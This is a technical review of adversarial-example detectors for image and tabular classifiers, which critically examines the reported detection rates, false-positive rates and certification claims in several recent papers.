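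Even a 5% FPR may be far too high. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) reports that anti-virus specialists tolerate a rate of about one in 10,000 or less. A test with 2,000 clean images is too small to measure performance at that rate, which would correspond to 0.2 false positives. Even at a 1% FPR, the verifier's detection rate depends on only the 20 clean images with the highest scores.

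### Does the budget explain the STL-10 result?

The same ℓ2 attack was much less effective on STL-10. The verifier's AUC was 87.9%, and it detected 62.0% of the attacks at a 5% FPR, a higher rate than for the ℓ∞ attack used in its training.

One possible explanation is that 3.0 is a large budget for a small picture and a modest one for a large picture. The verifier trained on changes of up to 8/255 per value, and the longest such change grows with the size of the image:

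| Image width and height | Longest change in ℓ∞ training | Change per value if an ℓ2 length of 3.0 is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 1.7 | 13.8/255 |
| 64 pixels | 3.5 | 6.9/255 |
| 96 pixels | 5.2 | 4.6/255 |

On images 32 pixels wide, the ℓ2 attacker can therefore make changes with a larger ℓ2 norm than any the verifier was trained on, but this stops being possible at a width of about 56 pixels.

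Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't state the size of their STL-10 images. The originals are 96 pixels wide, according to Stanford, which distributes the dataset. But a month earlier, in another paper on detectors, *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), they had shrunk them to 32 pixels. Their processing times suggest they didn't do so here. The verifier paper gives 1.405 milliseconds for STL-10 and 0.359 for CIFAR-10, and images of the same size should take about the same time. The ratio of 3.9 would fit 64-pixel images, which have four times as many values as CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images, or 96-pixel images if part of the processing time is fixed. Either size is large enough for the explanation to work.

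SVHN, the third dataset, also fits the pattern. Its images are 32 pixels wide, and the verifier with per-class thresholds caught only 4.9% of the ℓ2 attacks on them, about the same as the 4.4% on CIFAR-10.

Length can't be the only explanation, because an ℓ2 budget also lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. A length of 3.0 is enough to turn three black pixels white, while the verifier trained on images in which no value moved by more than 8/255. STL-10 also differs from the other two datasets in more than image size. A better test would vary only the budget, for instance cutting it to 1.7 on CIFAR-10 or raising it to 9.0 on 96-pixel STL-10 images. If budget is the explanation, the verifier should recover in the first case and fail in the second.

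### Which parts of the training matter

Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed parts of the training one at a time. Without the adaptive attacks, the verifier's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0% and 99.8% of the attacks got past it, so a second network gives no protection by itself. (The 81.7% comes from a separate comparison and is slightly above the three-run average of 79.1%.) Without distillation, the AUC hardly changed, but the verifier became less accurate on clean images.

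The activation signatures, which give the paper its title, made detection worse. Training the verifier without them raised its AUC from 79.1% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.5% to 85.5% on SVHN. The signatures did improve accuracy on clean images, mostly on CIFAR-10. The same trade-off appeared with a different network design.

### How strong the attacks were

Three different ℓ∞ attacks gave almost the same AUC on CIFAR-10, between 79.06% and 79.16%, so the verifier's resistance is unlikely to be due to a badly chosen step size or too few steps in the attacks. The agreement is weaker evidence that the attacks optimized the right objective, since a flaw in a shared objective would affect all three.

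*GraphRectify* trained its detectors only on static attacks, yet the main version had an average AUC of 91.5% on CIFAR-10 under attacks that targeted the classifier and detector together. That is higher than the verifier's AUC, and very hard to reconcile with the 1.0% that the verifier reached without adaptive training. The most likely reason is that the attack was weak. It gave the two losses equal weight in every test, and the classifier's loss can keep growing after the classifier is fooled, which weakens the attack on the detector. The detector that Metzen and colleagues trained on static attacks also looked sound until they tried the right weights for the two losses. *GraphRectify* gives no detection rates at a low FPR either.

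Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, used nearly the same design before the verifier. They trained one detector per class against attacks and rejected an image when the detector for the predicted class gave it a low score. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested this defense on CIFAR-10 with an attack that aimed at each wrong class in turn and kept the best result. The attack cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11% at a 5% FPR.

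The same approach could hurt the verifier. Its tests used attacks aimed at a set target class, and 57.2% of those got through on CIFAR-10. An attacker who only needs the classifier to be wrong has nine classes to try. If two attempts on the same image were independent, at least one would succeed 82% of the time. They aren't independent, because some images are harder to attack than others, but trying more classes can only help the attacker.

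## A detector that certifies it will catch small perturbations

Training on attacks helped the verifier against those attacks, but on small images it did little once the attacker switched to a different norm. A proof could avoid this problem by covering every change within a budget, including changes made by attacks not yet invented. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove such a result for ℓ2 budgets in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, and build two detectors on it. The full guarantee holds only for specially designed classifiers. For ordinary classifiers, the high detection rates have mostly been measured in tests, not proven.

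### The margin rule

A classifier gives each class a score, and the margin q is the top score minus the second highest. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L, changing the input by an ℓ2 distance of ε changes the vector of scores by an ℓ2 distance of at most Lε.

Suppose an attacker turns a cat photograph x into an image x′ that the classifier calls a truck. In x, the cat score leads the truck score by at least q(x). In x′, the truck score leads the cat score by at least q(x′). The gap between the two scores has therefore moved by at least q(x) + q(x′). It moves most when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, which is Lε/√2 each. Together that makes √2 × Lε, so

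q(x) + q(x′) ≤ √2 × L × ε

The defender sees only x′ and doesn't know q(x), but a margin is never negative. Dropping q(x) leaves

q(x′) ≤ √2 × L × ε

Every successful attack within the budget satisfies this inequality, so a defender who flags all inputs with a margin at or below √2 × Lε catches them all. The proof uses only the size of the change and the fact that the label changed, so it also covers adaptive attacks.

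If L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.71. Suppose the photograph scores 2.0 for "cat" and 1.4 for "truck". The most damaging change lowers the first score by 0.35 and raises the second by 0.35. The altered image then scores 1.75 for "truck" and 1.65 for "cat", and the detector flags it because the margin is 0.1. But the detector also flags the original photograph, because its margin of 0.6 is below the threshold too.

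The detector accepts a photograph with a margin above 0.71, and no change within the budget can alter that photograph's label. It therefore accepts exactly those inputs whose label the classifier could guarantee without the detector. This fits Florian Tramèr's proof that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. The false positives are the clean inputs that lie too close to a boundary for this guarantee.

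### Classifiers with a known constant

To use the rule, the defender needs a value of L that holds for all inputs. SortNet is a type of network whose design keeps L at 1, at some cost in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the rule caught every altered image in the tests on SortNet, as the proof requires. It flagged 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. (The paper's discussion gives 35% to 41% for the certified rule at 0.5, but those figures match its two uncertified detectors.)

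Zhang and colleagues compare this with a detector that flags an image if SortNet can't guarantee its label within ε. The two rules are the same. SortNet guarantees an image's label within a distance of q/(√2 × L), where q is the margin, and that distance is less than ε exactly when q is below √2 × Lε. On the same network, the two detectors should therefore flag the same images, but in the comparison the second flagged far more clean images than the margin rule, 59% at ε = 0.3 and 86% at ε = 0.5.

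The two tests may have used different constants or different networks. If the margin rule's threshold was too small, its false-positive rate would be lower, but the guarantee would no longer hold. A detection rate of 100% in the tests wouldn't rule this out, because ordinary attacks rarely reach the largest margin that the proof allows.

### Estimating the constant for ordinary classifiers

Nobody can compute a useful L for a typical image classifier. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by some factor, and multiplying these factors gives a simple upper limit on L. Twenty layers that can each double a difference give a limit of about a million, and a detector using that value would flag everything. The attention layers in transformers may have no upper limit at all.

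Zhang and colleagues replace L with an estimate for each input. Starting from the input z, the defender runs a ten-step attack within the budget ε to push the classifier away from its answer. The result is a second image z′. The estimate L′ comes from how much the margin fell along the way:

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 × ε)

Here q(z′) measures how far the original answer still leads, so it is negative if the label has changed. The simpler detector then puts z′ in the place of the unknown clean image and flags z if

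q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 × L′ × ε

Substituting L′ turns the right-hand side into q(z) − q(z′), so the Lipschitz estimate cancels out and the inequality reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore flags an image if the defender's own attack can change its label within ε. This makes it similar to A2D, which measures how much effort such an attack takes.

The justification for this test doesn't depend on L. If an attacker changed an image by ε, reversing that change restores the original image and its label. A perfect search would therefore find a label change for every successful attack within the budget. The real search takes ten steps and can fail.

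The second detector also moves the image in the opposite direction, to a nearby point where the classifier is most confident. Images close to a decision boundary usually have to move further to reach that point. This detector flags every image whose label the defender's attack changes, and sometimes a few more, which is why the two detectors have almost the same false-positive rates on CIFAR-10, 29.5% and 29.9% at ε = 0.1.

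### What the certificate covers

On CIFAR-10 with an ordinary VGG16 classifier, both detectors caught all the altered images in the main test, at budgets from 0.05 to 0.5. Between 62% and 83% of these images were certified (the abstract gives 62% to 82%). An image counts as certified if L′ is at least the value the inequality requires for that image and its clean original.

Only a tester with both the original and altered images can calculate that value, so the defender of a live service can't tell which alarms are certified. For the simpler detector and an attack that uses the whole budget, the condition requires the defender's attack to push the truck score at least as far behind as it was in the original cat photograph. Whenever that happens, the label has changed and the detector has already flagged the image. The certificate therefore confirms a detection that the tester can see, and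 it doesn't extend to the next altered image. SortNet's guarantee covers all altered images within the budget before anyone makes them.

The certified share also depends heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who makes the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the detectors still caught every adversarial example, but the certified share fell to between 3% and 30.5%. Taking the largest estimate from several searches raised it to between 67.5% and 99.5%. In the tests without an adaptive attacker, this change raised the false-positive rate by up to 7.3 percentage points.

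On ImageNet at ε = 0.1, the simpler detector caught 87.4% of the images altered by the same attack, and the second caught 99.0%. A stronger attacker could look for altered images on which the defender's search fails, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe such a test.

One weakness of that search is its step size. As published, each step changes every pixel value by a tenth of ε, so a single step on a 224 × 224 colour photograph is about 39 times as long as the whole budget. The search then shrinks the change back to the budget, which leaves little of the earlier steps.

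A better search would probably also flag more clean images. At ε = 1.0, the adaptive attack changed the classifier's label on 70.3% of ImageNet images, while the simpler detector flagged 54.8% of clean ones. If both figures come from the same classifier, the defender's search missed many label changes that were possible at that ε.

### How small the budgets are

The paper's best result is on ViT-B/16, a transformer ImageNet classifier. At ε = 0.1, the second detector caught 100% of altered images at an FPR of 3.6%, while A2D caught 89.5% at 11.2%. The comparison is less clear at larger budgets. At ε = 1.0, the second detector caught 99.3% at an FPR of 26.6%, while A2D caught 93.1%, still at 11.2%.

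An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is tiny for a photograph with 150,528 values. Spread evenly, it changes each value by 0.07 of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, and saving the image as an ordinary file would round the change away. An attacker who wants the change to survive could instead change about 650 values by one step each. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 from the earlier comparisons allows a change with an ℓ2 norm about 120 times as large.

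Attacks this small rarely work. At ε = 0.1, the attack in the main tests changed the classifier's answer on 4.7% of ImageNet images. The ImageNet tests used 500 images, so the 100% detection rate probably comes from a few dozen successful attacks. If the detector caught 30 out of 30, for example, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 90%.

The next table shows how the second detector's false-positive rate grows with the budget. All rates are percentages.

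| ℓ2 budget ε | MNIST | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 4.0 | | |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 29.9 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 75.8 | 20.0 | 23.7 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 93.6 | 32.2 | 32.8 | 15.4 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 99.7 | | 53.5 | 26.6 |

On the small CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 0.5 is enough to change every value by 2.3 steps, and the certified detector flags nearly every clean image at that budget. ContraNet, which Shen and colleagues list as CNet, caught 85% of the altered images at the same budget with an FPR of 9%. ContraNet offers no guarantee, but its lower FPR would keep the service usable.

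In Carlini and Wagner's re-test, fooling an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier took an average change of about 0.17. The detector's false-positive rate is 29.9% at ε = 0.1 and 56.1% at ε = 0.2, so setting ε to cover the average attack would give a rate between the two. On MNIST, the average attack took a change of 2.05, and the detector flags 47.5% of clean digits at ε = 2.0. The two papers used different classifiers, but rates near one half are expected because the detector flags the clean images that an attack of size ε can fool, which is roughly half of them at the average attack size.

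The detector is even less practical for ℓ∞ budgets. At 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, it caught every altered CIFAR-10 image but also flagged 90.5% of clean ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger Lipschitz constant under the ℓ∞ norm. Perturbation length alone explains much of it, since changing every value by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.43, where the table's rates are already very high.

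### Adversarial training and the false-positive rate

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the CIFAR-10 classifier with one adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, leaving the second detector unchanged. The detector's FPR at that budget fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and it still caught 99.6% of the altered images.

Adversarial training moves clean images further from the decision boundaries, so the defender's attack changes fewer labels. Without a detector, the new classifier kept its answer on about 68% of clean images when the defender attacked them. The detector refuses the other 32%, on which an attacker could have caused an error.

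Training on images with added random noise, which takes less computation, cut the false alarm rate to 51.5%. Zhang and colleagues don't give the retrained classifiers' accuracy on clean images next to these rates, so wrong answers may have replaced some of the false alarms.

### Guarantees about clean inputs

The margin rule guarantees that the detector catches every successful attack within the budget, but it does not limit false alarms, so a detector that flags every input satisfies it. A guarantee against false alarms alone would have a similar weakness, since a detector that never flags anything would satisfy it.

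Zhang and colleagues place the Certifiable Taboo Trap (CTT), an earlier detector, in the second group, saying it certifies that clean inputs pass but may miss attacks. The abstract of *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020), which introduced CTT, describes a different guarantee, that CTT will detect adversarial inputs of certain ℓ∞ sizes if the test data have the same distribution as the training data.

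In Zhang and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, CTT raised false alarms on 3.0% or 6.4% of clean images, depending on the version. It also missed many small attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.01, the stricter version caught 16.6% of the altered images at its FPR of 3.0%, while the second margin detector caught all of them at the same FPR. Against a larger, cruder attack of size 0.04, CTT caught 93.1% at an FPR of 3.0%, and the margin detector caught 100% at an FPR of 13.0%.

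A service that sends every alarm to a person may prefer CTT's low and constant false-positive rate. A door lock that can ask for a second proof of identity can tolerate more false alarms, and its owner may care more about misses. A defender who wants a guarantee against misses can also train the classifier and detector together, as *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* proposed in 2021. Zhang and colleagues, however, wanted a method for classifiers already in use.

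### What the Gromov–Wasserstein theorem proves

*Provable Adversarial Detection*, also from October 2026, offers a guarantee based on geometry. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) represent each image both as the list of values inside the classifier, where images of the same class lie close together, and as the image itself with its pixel values rounded using prime numbers. With a resolution of two digits, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. A secret bit for each pixel value determines whether it becomes 0.37 or 0.41.

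An attack should move the image a long way in the first view and only a little in the second. The detector measures this mismatch as the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the image's neighbours in the two views. This distance depends only on how far apart the points are within each set, so the two sets can lie in different spaces. For example, if the pairwise distances between three neighbours are 1, 1 and 2 in both views, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is zero.

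The detector computes four such distances and two scores for how much the mix of class labels among the neighbours differs between the views. An SVM uses these six numbers to decide whether an image is adversarial. On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was above 95% for 12 of 13 attacks, including 97.9% for AutoAttack. If half of the test images were clean, 97.9% accuracy means an FPR of at most 4.2%.

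The main theorem states that, with high probability, the distances for a clean image and its altered version differ by at least τ, where

τ = max(τ₁, τ₂, 0)

The first two terms compare a lower bound on one distance with an upper bound on the other. If both terms are negative, τ is zero, and the theorem guarantees only that two numbers differ by at least zero, which is true of any two numbers. A separate result guarantees few errors from a simple threshold, but only if τ is positive.

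Kaul and colleagues argue that τ grows with the square of the perturbation size. But their assumption only sets an upper limit on how far, on average, an attack moves an image inside the classifier, which doesn't guarantee that the image moves far enough to create a gap. Another of their results subtracts this movement from the gap, and the guaranteed distance for altered images shrinks as the perturbation grows.

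One of the paper's examples suggests that the guarantee may be useless in practice. The lower limit for an altered image is positive only if the gap between its nearer and farther neighbours inside the classifier exceeds the spread of its neighbours in the rounded view. The gap in the example is 3.567. Two CIFAR-10 photographs whose values differ by 0.1 on average are at least 5.5 apart, and fine rounding hardly changes that distance. If the example comes from CIFAR-10, the spread almost certainly exceeds the gap, which makes the lower limit zero.

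The theorem also covers only comparisons with an image's nearest neighbours, while the tested detector adds comparisons with group centres across the whole dataset. Accuracy on four attacks was between 62.5% and 76.2% with the nearest-neighbour comparisons alone, and between 97% and 98% with both kinds. Most of the detector's success therefore depends on features the theorem doesn't cover.

Detection fell to between 84% and 90% under adaptive attacks, in which the attackers knew how the detector worked but not the secret bits. At four digits, the resolution that Kaul and colleagues use as a practical example, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart. The two possible values of a pixel therefore differ by at most 0.0036, which is less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. An attacker who guesses every bit wrongly still knows the rounded image almost exactly, so keeping the bits secret probably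 adds little protection.

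## Detectors for ordinary tables of records

A guarantee that covers every change up to an ℓ2 length of 0.5 has a clear meaning for photographs, because all their values measure brightness. A bank's payment record may hold an amount in dollars, a type of phone, an email provider and a type of card, and there is no natural way to add up changes across such different columns. Attackers can't alter some columns at all, and the values in others depend on each other.

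*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) reports that altered records fooled a fraud-detection system in commercial use 13.6% of the time. The researchers first had to adapt attacks to columns they couldn't edit and to data in which fraud is rare.

### What counts as a small change to a record

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) uses the example of a fraudulent payment recorded in two columns, the amount ($200) and the type of phone (Android). Image researchers limit the size of a change so that people won't notice it, but it is hard to say whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is noticeable. The fraudster may not care whether it is, because a $2,000 payment that gets past the model earns more than a $200 one.

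Norms also treat all changes of category alike. Models usually receive a category as a set of columns with one 1 and the rest 0, so an Android phone might be (1, 0, 0) and an iPhone (0, 1, 0). Any switch from one category to another then has an ℓ2 length of √2, or about 1.41. Kireev and colleagues suggest measuring what a change costs the attacker. For a public dataset of about 600,000 payments, they estimated these costs, taking the price of a card from darknet markets:

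| Column changed | ℓ2 length | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Type of device | 1.41 | $0.10 |
| Email provider | 1.41 | $0.20 |
| Type of payment card | 1.41 | $20 |

The cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of changing each column. The cost of changing a column can depend on the direction of the change, since an applicant may find it harder to raise a reported income than to lower it. For home-loan applications, the estimates run from $0.10 for a new email address to $1,000 for a fake diploma.

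Their attack starts from a payment and tries every change to a single column. It keeps the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar, then repeats until the model's answer flips or it reaches the spending limit. Averaged over three kinds of model, it flipped 45% of the answers with a $10 limit, 57% with a $30 limit and 68% with no limit.

An attacker also weighs the cost against the gain, and a detector reduces the expected gain. If a flagged payment earns nothing, the attacker's expected profit is

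(1 − TPR) × gain − cost

If an attacker spends $0.30 on a new device and email provider to make a $200 payment, the attack stays profitable until the detector catches 99.85% of such payments. If the attacker also needs a new card, the cost rises to $20.30 and the break-even point falls to about 90%. A detector that catches 95% would make the second attack unprofitable but not the first. Other losses, such as a closed account, would lower both break-even points.

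A fraudster who buys an iPhone and uses it to pay puts no false values in the record, so a detector can only look for unusual combinations of values.

Defenders of tabular models often know which columns an attacker can change and can train a model without them, which is not an option for image classifiers. Kireev and colleagues found that this cut accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on payment data, but only from 77.5% to 77.3% on a dataset of Twitter bots. A detector for changes to those columns would therefore add little on the Twitter bot dataset.

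### Comparing a record with its neighbours

Wawrowski, Biczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data*, tested a detector on 22 public datasets. They report a balanced accuracy above 0.94 and miss rates between 0.02 and 0.10. This black-box detector uses only the inputs and outputs of the model under attack.

The first step is to build a surrogate, a second model that imitates the original. The surrogate consists of 2,500 approximation reducts, which are small sets of columns that predict the answer almost as well as all the columns together. In the paper's example, income and credit score are enough to explain a loan decision, so they form a reduct without age. Two records are neighbours if they have the same values in every column of at least one reduct.

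For each new record, the method finds its neighbours in a set of trusted records and computes eight diagnostic numbers. One is the number of neighbours, and another is how uncertain the surrogate is about its answer. A third, called prediction consistency, is the share of neighbours whose true label matches the model's answer for the new record:

PC(x) = (neighbours whose true label is the model's answer for x) / (all neighbours of x)

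Finally, a random forest or XGBoost classifier learns to tell attacked data from clean data using these diagnostics.

Wawrowski and colleagues also derived a rule from their results that flags a record if its uncertainty is below 0.23 and its prediction consistency is below 0.35. Suppose a loan application has ten neighbours and the bank rejected eight of them. If the model approves the application, its prediction consistency is 0.2. If the surrogate gives approval a probability of 97%, its uncertainty is 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rule flags the application. The idea resembles the density score of Feinman and colleagues, which checks whether an image lies near training images of the class the classifier chose. The rule doesn't need the new record's true label, so a bank could use it on one application at a time, but the paper reports no detection or false-positive rate for it.

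The attacked models were logistic regression, a support vector machine, XGBoost and a small neural network. Three of the seven attacks follow the model's gradient: the fast gradient method, its repeated version BIM, and PGD. ZOO estimates the gradient from many queries, and HopSkipJump needs only the model's predicted labels. PermuteAttack was designed for tables and can keep values within limits, such as non-negative ages. The seventh attack adds random noise.

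None of these attacks was adaptive. Wawrowski and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an attacker who knew the method could look for changes that keep a record consistent with its neighbours. Carlini and Wagner evaded the density score in much the same way.

### The false-positive rate behind a balanced accuracy of 0.94

The paper doesn't report false-positive rates, but they follow from the balanced accuracy and the miss rate:

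FPR = 2 − miss rate − 2 × balanced accuracy

If balanced accuracy is at least 0.94, the FPR is at most 10% at a miss rate of 0.02 and at most 2% at a miss rate of 0.10. The second bound does not hold, so it is not evidence that the detector is precise.

The miss rate of 0.10 comes from a test in which Wawrowski and colleagues left one attack out of the training data and then tested the detector on it. In every version of this test, the precision is 1.00 and the balanced accuracy equals the detection rate. This would be expected if the test data contained no clean examples, because the detector could then raise no false alarms. The miss rate is also doubtful because the detection rate listed with it is 0.96, which would mean a miss rate of 0.04.

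The other tests do include clean data. Their implied false-positive rates, which rounding makes uncertain by one or two percentage points, are:

| Data held out for testing | XGBoost | Random forest | XGBoost, without the model's accuracy | Random forest, without the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 8% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| One dataset | 6% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| One type of attacked model | 4% | 8% | 14% | 8% |

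In the last two columns, the detector no longer receives the attacked model's balanced accuracy on the data under test. This was its most useful input, as expected, since the attacks typically lowered that accuracy by about 0.7. But computing it requires the true labels, which a defender would not normally have. Without this input, the random forest flagged about a quarter of clean data from a dataset it had not seen in training.

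Several of the remaining inputs also require each record's true label. One is the share of neighbours with the same true label as the record. A bank, however, usually learns whether a payment was fraudulent only after it has gone through.

These rates also don't apply to single records. The detector averages the diagnostics over a whole dataset, so a false alarm means that it flagged an entire clean dataset as attacked. With 22 datasets and four types of model, there are at most 88 clean cases, so an FPR of 8% means at most about seven false alarms. Averaging works when an attacker alters every record, as in these tests, but if only one payment in 10,000 is an attack, the average barely changes.

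Wawrowski and colleagues also varied the size of the changes for the fast gradient method, from 0 to 0.2. Balanced accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.98, but they give only one figure for all sizes together, so readers can't tell whether small changes were harder to detect. At least seven of the 22 datasets describe handwritten digits, which have no categories or fixed columns, rather than typical business records.

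### Attacks that keep dependent columns consistent

Some altered records contain values that are inconsistent with each other. A patient who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 80 kg has a body mass index of 27.7. If an attacker lowers the weight to 70 kg and leaves the index unchanged, a defender can find the error by recalculating the index, which should be 24.2. This check raises false alarms only on records that already contain mistakes.

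A careful attacker would update the index too. This is harder when the attacker doesn't know the formula or can't see all of its inputs, as with many medical severity scores. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, solve this with regression. For each dependent column, the attacker trains a model on clean records to predict that column from the others. After each change to a record, the attacker uses these models to recompute the dependent columns. The method fails if the dependent columns also depend on each other, because the attacker then has no column to recompute first.

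The experiments used three datasets. The first has 4,971 Twitter users, whom people had labelled as hateful or not, and the attacker can change 109 of its 115 columns. The second has 83,978 intensive-care patients, the task is to predict whether they die, and the attacker can change 45 of its 74 columns. The third has 54,825 records of video broadcasts, and the attacker can change only nine of its 23 columns. Only the intensive-care data had dependent columns that needed regression models, four in all, including parts of a severity score and blood-pressure readings.

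Two of the attacks query the target model repeatedly. The boundary attack starts from a large random change that fools the model and gradually shrinks it. HopSkipJump does the same more precisely, but used about 120,000 queries per record on the patient data. Five other attacks train a substitute neural network, alter the record until it fools the substitute, and then send it to the real model in a single query. One picks at random which columns to change, and the other four pick the columns that matter most to a tree-based model.

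### One anomaly detector for each class

Itzhakev and colleagues also propose a detector, Class-Specific Anomaly Detection (CSAD). Instead of training one anomaly detector on all clean records, CSAD trains one for each class and checks a new record with the detector for the class the model predicted. If an applicant with a poor credit score slightly raises their stated income and the model approves the application, it may look ordinary among all applications but unusual among approved ones.

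The experiments used two kinds of anomaly detector. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values and flags records that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each record, and flags those with a rebuilding error more than two standard deviations above the class average. The isolation forest was then set to match the autoencoder's false-positive rates, which for the two classes were 0.7% and 5.0% on the Twitter data, 3.1% and 3.6% on the patient data, and 0.1% and 1.5% on the video data.

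The next table shows how often each attack fooled the model and how often the isolation forest flagged the records that fooled it. The ranges cover the four target models, all built from decision trees.

| Attack | Twitter: fooled | Flagged | Patients: fooled | Flagged | Video: fooled | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 100% | 100% | 99–100% | 95–97% | 66–83% | up to 25% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | up to about 50% | 98–99% | 20–30% | 50–68% | under 25% |
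| Substitute, random columns | 3–14% | 14–29% | 8–21% | 50–65% | about 50% | about 0% |
| Substitute, important columns | 20–86% | up to 20% | 16–49% | under 30% | about 50% | about 0% |

The autoencoder was usually worse. On the Twitter data, it caught half of the boundary attack's records, all from one class and none from the other. The class it missed has the stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 0.7%, which may partly explain the misses. Strict thresholds may also help explain the low detection rates on the video data.

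It is difficult to say how much harder the consistent records are to flag, because Itzhakev and colleagues included the regression step in every attack on the patient data. The closest comparison is between the substitute attacks. The isolation forest flagged 50% to 65% of the successful records when the columns were chosen at random, and fewer than 30% when the attack used important columns. Both versions repaired the dependent columns, so the difference comes from the choice of columns. HopSkipJump was as hard to detect as the version with important columns, even though its changes weren't designed to preserve relationships between columns beyond the four repaired ones.

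The substitute attacks look hard to detect partly because the detection rates count only attempts that fooled the model. On the patient data, HopSkipJump both fooled the model and escaped the isolation forest in about 70% to 80% of attempts. The substitute attacks fooled the model in at most 49% of attempts, so they can't have done both more often than that. A detector that flags long runs of similar queries might work better against HopSkipJump than one that examines each record separately.

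Even these rates are for attackers who ignored the detector. An attacker could train an isolation forest on similar data and discard any altered record it flags, much as the substitute attacks use a copy of the model.

Another version of CSAD uses SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each column. For every column and class, it records the lowest and highest contribution among clean training records, and it flags a new record if any contribution falls outside its range. Itzhakev and colleagues found that separate ranges for each class usually caught more adversarial records than one range for all classes. The largest difference was on the video data, where the separate ranges caught 87.6% of the HopSkipJump records and the single range caught none.

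The paper gives no false-positive rate for this version, and the rate may be high. The Twitter data has 544 hateful users, of whom about 408 are in the training set. If contributions varied continuously, a new clean record's contribution in any one column would fall outside the range of those 408 about 0.5% of the time. Over 115 independent columns, that would flag about 43% of the clean users the model calls hateful. The real rate is probably lower, because the columns are not independent and tree models often give many records the same contribution. Still, this version caught only 26% of the boundary attack's records for one of the Twitter models, which may be no better than chance.

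The range for one class always lies inside the range for all classes, so separate ranges should catch every record that the single range catches. They therefore increase detections and false alarms. But the single range caught more in nine of the paper's 84 comparisons, so the two versions must have differed in some other way.

### Perturbation size and detection in tables

On the Twitter data, the query attacks changed about 103 columns per record and the substitute attacks about seven, and the isolation forest caught far more of the query attacks. Similarly, image detectors that look for traces of tampering work better on larger changes.

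In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) measured how often five gradient attacks produced statistical outliers, using four models and 11 datasets. They rescaled numerical columns to run from 0 to 1, then counted an altered record as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance passed a threshold that 5% of normally distributed data would exceed. The table shows the share of outliers on the three datasets that mix numbers and categories.

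| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | about 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| Electricity (price changes) | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |

The first three attacks had a budget of 0.3 per column, which would let them change an age by up to 22 years in a column that runs from 17 to 90. DeepFool and C&W look for small changes. On the Adult data, their changes had average ℓ2 lengths of at most 0.41, while those of the other three attacks were mostly between 0.64 and 1.96.

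Some of C&W's low outlier rates may come from failed attacks, since the rate includes every record and C&W's average change on some models was 0.00. But on the Electricity data, C&W fooled three of the four models almost every time and still produced few outliers.

The text of *TabAttackBench* describes a distance from the dataset, but its formula measures the distance from the altered record to its own original. If the code follows the formula, the outlier rate is just another measure of the size of the change, and a defender couldn't compute it because they never see the original. The benchmark's outlier results for these datasets also omit the rate for clean records.

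Some of the large changes can be detected without statistics. In the Adult data, eight categorical features take up 99 columns of zeros and ones. Changing a feature to another valid value alters two of these columns, so a valid record can differ from its original in at most 16. PGD altered about half of the 99, so the resulting records must contain impossible values, such as two marital statuses at once or a fraction of one. A simple validity check would catch them all without flagging any valid record.

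The same budget can also affect different datasets very differently. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, ran FGSM with a budget of 0.5 on six datasets. The table shows the results for a simple neural network beside those of the paper's own attack.

| Dataset | Columns | Categories among them | FGSM: outliers | New attack: fooled model | New attack: outliers |
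|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 86 | 29 | 100% | 98% | 18% |
| Forest cover | 54 | 44 | 100% | 89% | 36% |
| Adult | 12 | 8 | 78% | 51% | 17% |
| German loans | 19 | 11 | 78% | 9% | 0% |
| Electricity | 8 | 1 | 0% | 80% | 3% |
| Pen-drawn digits | 16 | 0 | 0% | 91% | 6% |

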